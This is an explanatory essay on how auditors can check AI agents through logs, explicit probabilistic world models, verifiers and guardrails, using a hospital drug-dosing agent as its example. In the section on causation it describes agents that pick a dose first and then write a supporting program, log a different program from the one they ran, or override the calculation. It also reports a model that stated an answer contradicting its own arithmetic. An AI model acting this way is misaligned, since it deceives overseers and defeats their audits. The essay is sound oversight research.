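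| Clearance (litres per hour) | Posterior probability | Drug level at 64 mg per hour (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 12.8 |

The agent aims for an average predicted level of 15 mg per litre, which requires about 64 mg per hour. The hospital allows at most a 5% chance of a level above 20. The program calculates a 4% chance, so the order complies.

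### What an auditor needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The table applies them to the antibiotic order.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the program, posterior and logs can show | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The data, the calculation and the recommended rate | The order that actually reached the pump |
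| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The steps that led to the accepted program | Discarded programs, retries and overrides |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | A 4% chance of too high a level, against a limit of 5% | Whether a pharmacist approved the order |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The line of code behind each assumption | Whether that line came from a doctor, a guideline or the language model |
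| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Whether the logged data and program reproduce the logged posterior | Whether somebody changed all of them together |

An action can appear in a log and still be impossible to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged without its arguments or the data it returned. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a log that records the rate of 64 mg per hour but not the blood test results.

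Missing context can make a bad decision look sound. Suppose the language model wrote five programs, and the first four estimated a more than 5% chance that the level would be too high. A log with only the fifth program would make it look as if the order had complied on the first attempt. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

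The program contributes most to policy checkability. An auditor who checks a rule against a record may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't settle the question. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that the log never includes, however many events the log contains. For example, if a hospital requires a pharmacist's approval and the log has no field for approvals, the posterior can't settle whether the agent complied.

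Their framework covers only rules about the structure of events, such as "this tool requires prior approval". They leave open which rules about meaning a machine could check. "Do not order a dangerous dose" is a rule about meaning, and the dosing program turns it into a number that anyone can compare with the limit. The verdict then depends on the program's assumptions about drug clearance.

One scheme defines four levels of evidence integrity. At the lowest level, anyone can change an entry without detection. The second level uses logs that only allow additions, the third uses logs in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and the fourth uses logs with digital signatures that outsiders can check. A signature shows that nobody has altered the entry since the system signed it, but it doesn't show that the entry is true.

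Much of this is possible without a probabilistic program. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a tool that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It also produced signed records with full arguments and outputs, but captured only the immediate source of an action, not the whole chain of delegation behind it. The researchers note that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system.

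### The case for a separate model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make an ambitious case for explicit models. Their proposal combines a world model, kept separate from the agent, with two other parts:

- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which in their usage must provide a guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm

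The agent can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier. People don't need to read a long proof, since a few hundred lines of code can check it, but they still have to judge the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be much easier to understand than the agent. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Regulators can also challenge assumptions that are written down, as they do in other safety-critical industries.

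Language models could write these world models as probabilistic programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be readable by default if the language models learned from human code. They rate world models from level 0, meaning no world model, to level 5, where the safety guarantee covers every possible world. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. Readable code makes an audit possible, but level 3 still requires domain experts to audit the whole model.

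*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a related system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing its own goals. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to calculate the probabilities of answers to questions. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop this approach.

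Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. In this role, the dosing program would allow an order for 64 mg per hour but block one for 90 mg per hour, which has a 60% chance of taking the drug above the limit.

People could also ask Scientist AI to justify each step of an explanation. However, the plan relies on neural networks to approximate the probabilities. An auditor could ask the network the same question again but, unlike with the three clearances in the hospital example, could not follow its calculation line by line.

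Like Delgrange's proposal for formal checks, both papers describe research programmes, so they do not show that auditors do better with such systems.

### Reading and rerunning the model

Four properties of an explicit model are easy to confuse: people can read it, they can rerun it, it determined the action, and it is correct. People could read the dosing program even if the log lacked the data needed to rerun it. The program could rerun perfectly even if the language model had copied the rate from another patient's chart instead of using the program's result. And the program could have determined the rate while being wrong about the patient's kidneys.

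A program's readability depends partly on its size. A dosing program may fit on a page, but PoE-World's program for one Atari game had over 4,000 lines. Wahl and colleagues relied on a language model to sort the 1,445 programs from their neuron experiment. Labels can also mislead a reader, as with the score bonuses named "regularisation".

People can also miss mistakes in a small model that they can see in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others saw the same predictions and how the model worked. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment.

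Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at anticipating its predictions, but the experiments did not show that they followed them more closely. Participants who could see how a model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This result is a reason not to assume that transparency leads to better oversight, though it may not apply fully to professional audits. The participants were estimating prices, not looking for faults in a model. A pharmacist knows the drug and can rerun the dosing program with a lower clearance to see what happens.

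To rerun a program, an auditor needs a log of its code, the blood test results, the version of the inference engine and the random seed, a number that fixes the engine's random draws. The log should also include the language model's output, since the same prompt may produce a different program next time. Suppose the engine estimates the 4% risk from 1,000 independent draws and the log omits the seed. The standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so about one rerun in twenty would put the risk above the 5% limit, which an auditor could mistake for a violation.

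Long logs are also hard to audit because the auditor has to find the entries that matter. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that turns the record of an agent's session into a graph. Its links show, for instance, which action produced a file, which test checked it and which claim it supports. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and work back to the evidence. In the hospital, a reviewer could trace "4% risk" back to the posterior, then to the program and the blood tests.

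The researchers demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air pollution data, and the graph linked a failed script to its repair and to the final tables. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library. The first version passed its tests, and the agent only later checked how the function should handle missing inputs and added a fix. The graph shows this order of events, which can't be seen in the finished code.

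Both demonstrations show what a reviewer could find, but the paper reports no user study and no measure of how many errors reviewers caught. A language model also builds most of the graph, grouping related records and linking evidence to claims. Kim, Miao and Liu warn that these groupings and links can be wrong, so the tool keeps the original records available.

### Did the model cause the action?

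Language models sometimes work out one answer and give another. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, gave six models school maths problems with a confident but wrong hint. Accuracy fell by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B calculated that 20 + 25 = 45 and then answered 50 to agree with the hint.

Another language model then audited the reasoning. It did not have the correct answers and checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. When its criticism was firm, accuracy rose by another 2.6 to 6.4 points.

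The method worked less well on questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected 77% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model that made them, but about half of the detected errors remained after revision. The criticism also led models to abandon 21% to 32% of their correct answers. In 51 cases, no intervention corrected any of the models. Their reasoning in these cases was consistent but wrong, and an audit for contradictions cannot detect that kind of error. The audited models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

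In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made reasoning easier to check by changing its format. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, to write each step in a Python-like style, with a named operation, its inputs and its outputs. Ordinary code can then test, for example, whether the model evaluated every rule it was supposed to apply.

The researchers used medical calculations based on patients' notes. Some involved adding up points under a set of rules, and others a formula. The table shows how often the model's reasoning failed four of the audits, and how accurate its final answers were.

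| Task | What the audit tests | Failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The points add up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Rules | There is one evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Formulas | The output has the right format | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | The arithmetic is correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

A failed audit was a useful warning on the rule-based tasks, but more than half of the answers that passed were still wrong. On the formula tasks, arithmetic errors made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the audit required exact arithmetic, while a final answer only had to be close enough.

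Leng and colleagues also measured how typical each sequence of steps was. With their own model on the formula tasks, accuracy was 97% for the most typical third of the sequences and 72% for the least typical third. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based tasks, accuracy was lower for typical sequences (32%) than for atypical ones (46%), though the difference was not statistically significant. An unusual sequence of steps is therefore not a reliable sign of error for every model and task.

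No computer executes these steps. The language model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so the answer may not depend on the reasoning. A probabilistic program is better in this respect, because an engine runs it and the posterior really does come from the code and the data. The agent can still act on something else in several ways:

- The language model reads the posterior but writes the order itself, and raises the rate because a doctor's note asks for "aggressive treatment".
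- It settles on 64 mg per hour first and then writes a program that supports this rate.
- The agent runs one version of the program and logs another.
- The pump interprets the number in different units.

A better design can rule out most of these problems. Fixed code would calculate the rate from the posterior and send it to the pump, and the language model would have no other way to issue a command. Before the pump started, the system would save the program, data, seed and command in one signed entry. The pump would then report the rate it actually delivered, in stated units.

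An auditor can also change the posterior to test whether the program controls the rate. If reduced kidney function shifts the probabilities to 0.9 for a clearance of 3 litres per hour and 0.1 for a clearance of 4, the calculated rate falls to 46 mg per hour. If the agent still orders 64, something other than the program is setting the rate. The auditor should repeat the test on many cases, because an agent may override the program only occasionally.

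This design still lets the language model pick a rate first and then choose a program that produces it. For example, a prior that puts all its weight on a clearance of 5 litres per hour would raise the rate to 75 mg per hour, whatever the blood tests showed. The hospital could make this harder by requiring the language model to submit the program before it receives the patient's results, much as Domke withheld the data values in his experiments.

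A guardrail needs a different test because, in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model must be able to stop an action but does not have to be the reason for it. The auditor would check that every order went through the guardrail and that the pump did not carry out any order the guardrail rejected.

### Is the model right?

Suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and the true clearance is 2 litres per hour. At 64 mg per hour, the drug would reach 32 mg per litre, far above the limit of 20. The program gave this clearance a probability of zero. An auditor could read the program, rerun it and confirm that it set the rate, and still not discover the error.

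Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI see this as the central difficulty. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For instance, engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

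He also doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models of the most serious threats or collect the data those models need. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

One commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson was attacking a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention much narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and these do not require simulating a whole body. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, answered that engineers can design systems whose safety can be verified, and don't have to verify every existing system.

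Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that a program will never harm anything else is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world could be vulnerable. Even a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong. With an explicit model, those assumptions are at least written down. They also recognise that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and accurate. They suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the agent to be safe under all of them. In the hospital,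 that could mean checking that an order is safe whether or not a nurse interrupts the infusion.

These replies are more convincing for auditing than for guarantees. An auditor can question the three clearances because they are written down, and a kidney specialist might notice that the list is too short. But nobody can read an assumption that the program leaves out, such as another drug that slows clearance. Dickson's examples are also less convincing for a narrow task like dosing, which needs an estimate of clearance, not a simulation of the whole body.

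Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that originally aimed, in 2024, to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA still lists energy grids and clinical trial design among the possible applications, but in May 2026 it narrowed the programme's focus to building tools and applying them to cybersecurity. Accurate world models are most realistic for software, because engineers can specify much of the environment exactly.

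A model that is safe to use today may also become inaccurate later. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this by compounding the risk over time, as with prediction errors over many steps. Suppose an order is safe whenever the model is right, and the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong in each hour. A 72-hour infusion then stays safe with a probability of at least 93%, but the 0.1% figure is hard to justify.

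Monitoring can provide some of the missing evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a safe backup if any appear. The University of York similarly says that self-driving cars must detect when conditions such as visibility no longer match those used to validate them, and work out how the mismatch affects safety.

An explicit model makes such monitoring easier because its predictions are on record. At 64 mg per hour, the dosing program allows a steady level of at most 21.3 mg per litre. If a third blood test shows 28, and measurement error cannot explain the gap, the program's model does not fit this patient. The pump could then switch to a safe rate before the level reached 32.

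### An experiment with auditors

None of these audits compared people who had an explicit probabilistic program with people who did not. The hospital agent suggests how such an experiment could work. Pharmacists would review the same set of dosing decisions, some with faults and some without, after being assigned at random to one of three groups:

- One group would receive the agent's log and a written explanation of each order.
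- Another would also receive the text of the program and its posterior.
- The last would also be able to change the program's inputs and rerun it.

The faults should be present whether or not the reviewer can see the program. They could include a blood test entered in the wrong units, a range of clearances that excludes kidney failure, an order that differs from the calculated rate, and a program written to support a rate the agent had already chosen. The researchers would record how many faults each group found, how many sound decisions it rejected, whether it identified each fault's cause, and how long it took.

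The experiment would need about 170 independent reviews of faulty decisions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of faults found. It would need more in practice, because each pharmacist would review several decisions. Results for each type of fault would matter more than the average, since a program that helps reviewers find wrong units could also make them more willing to trust a calculation that leaves out kidney failure.
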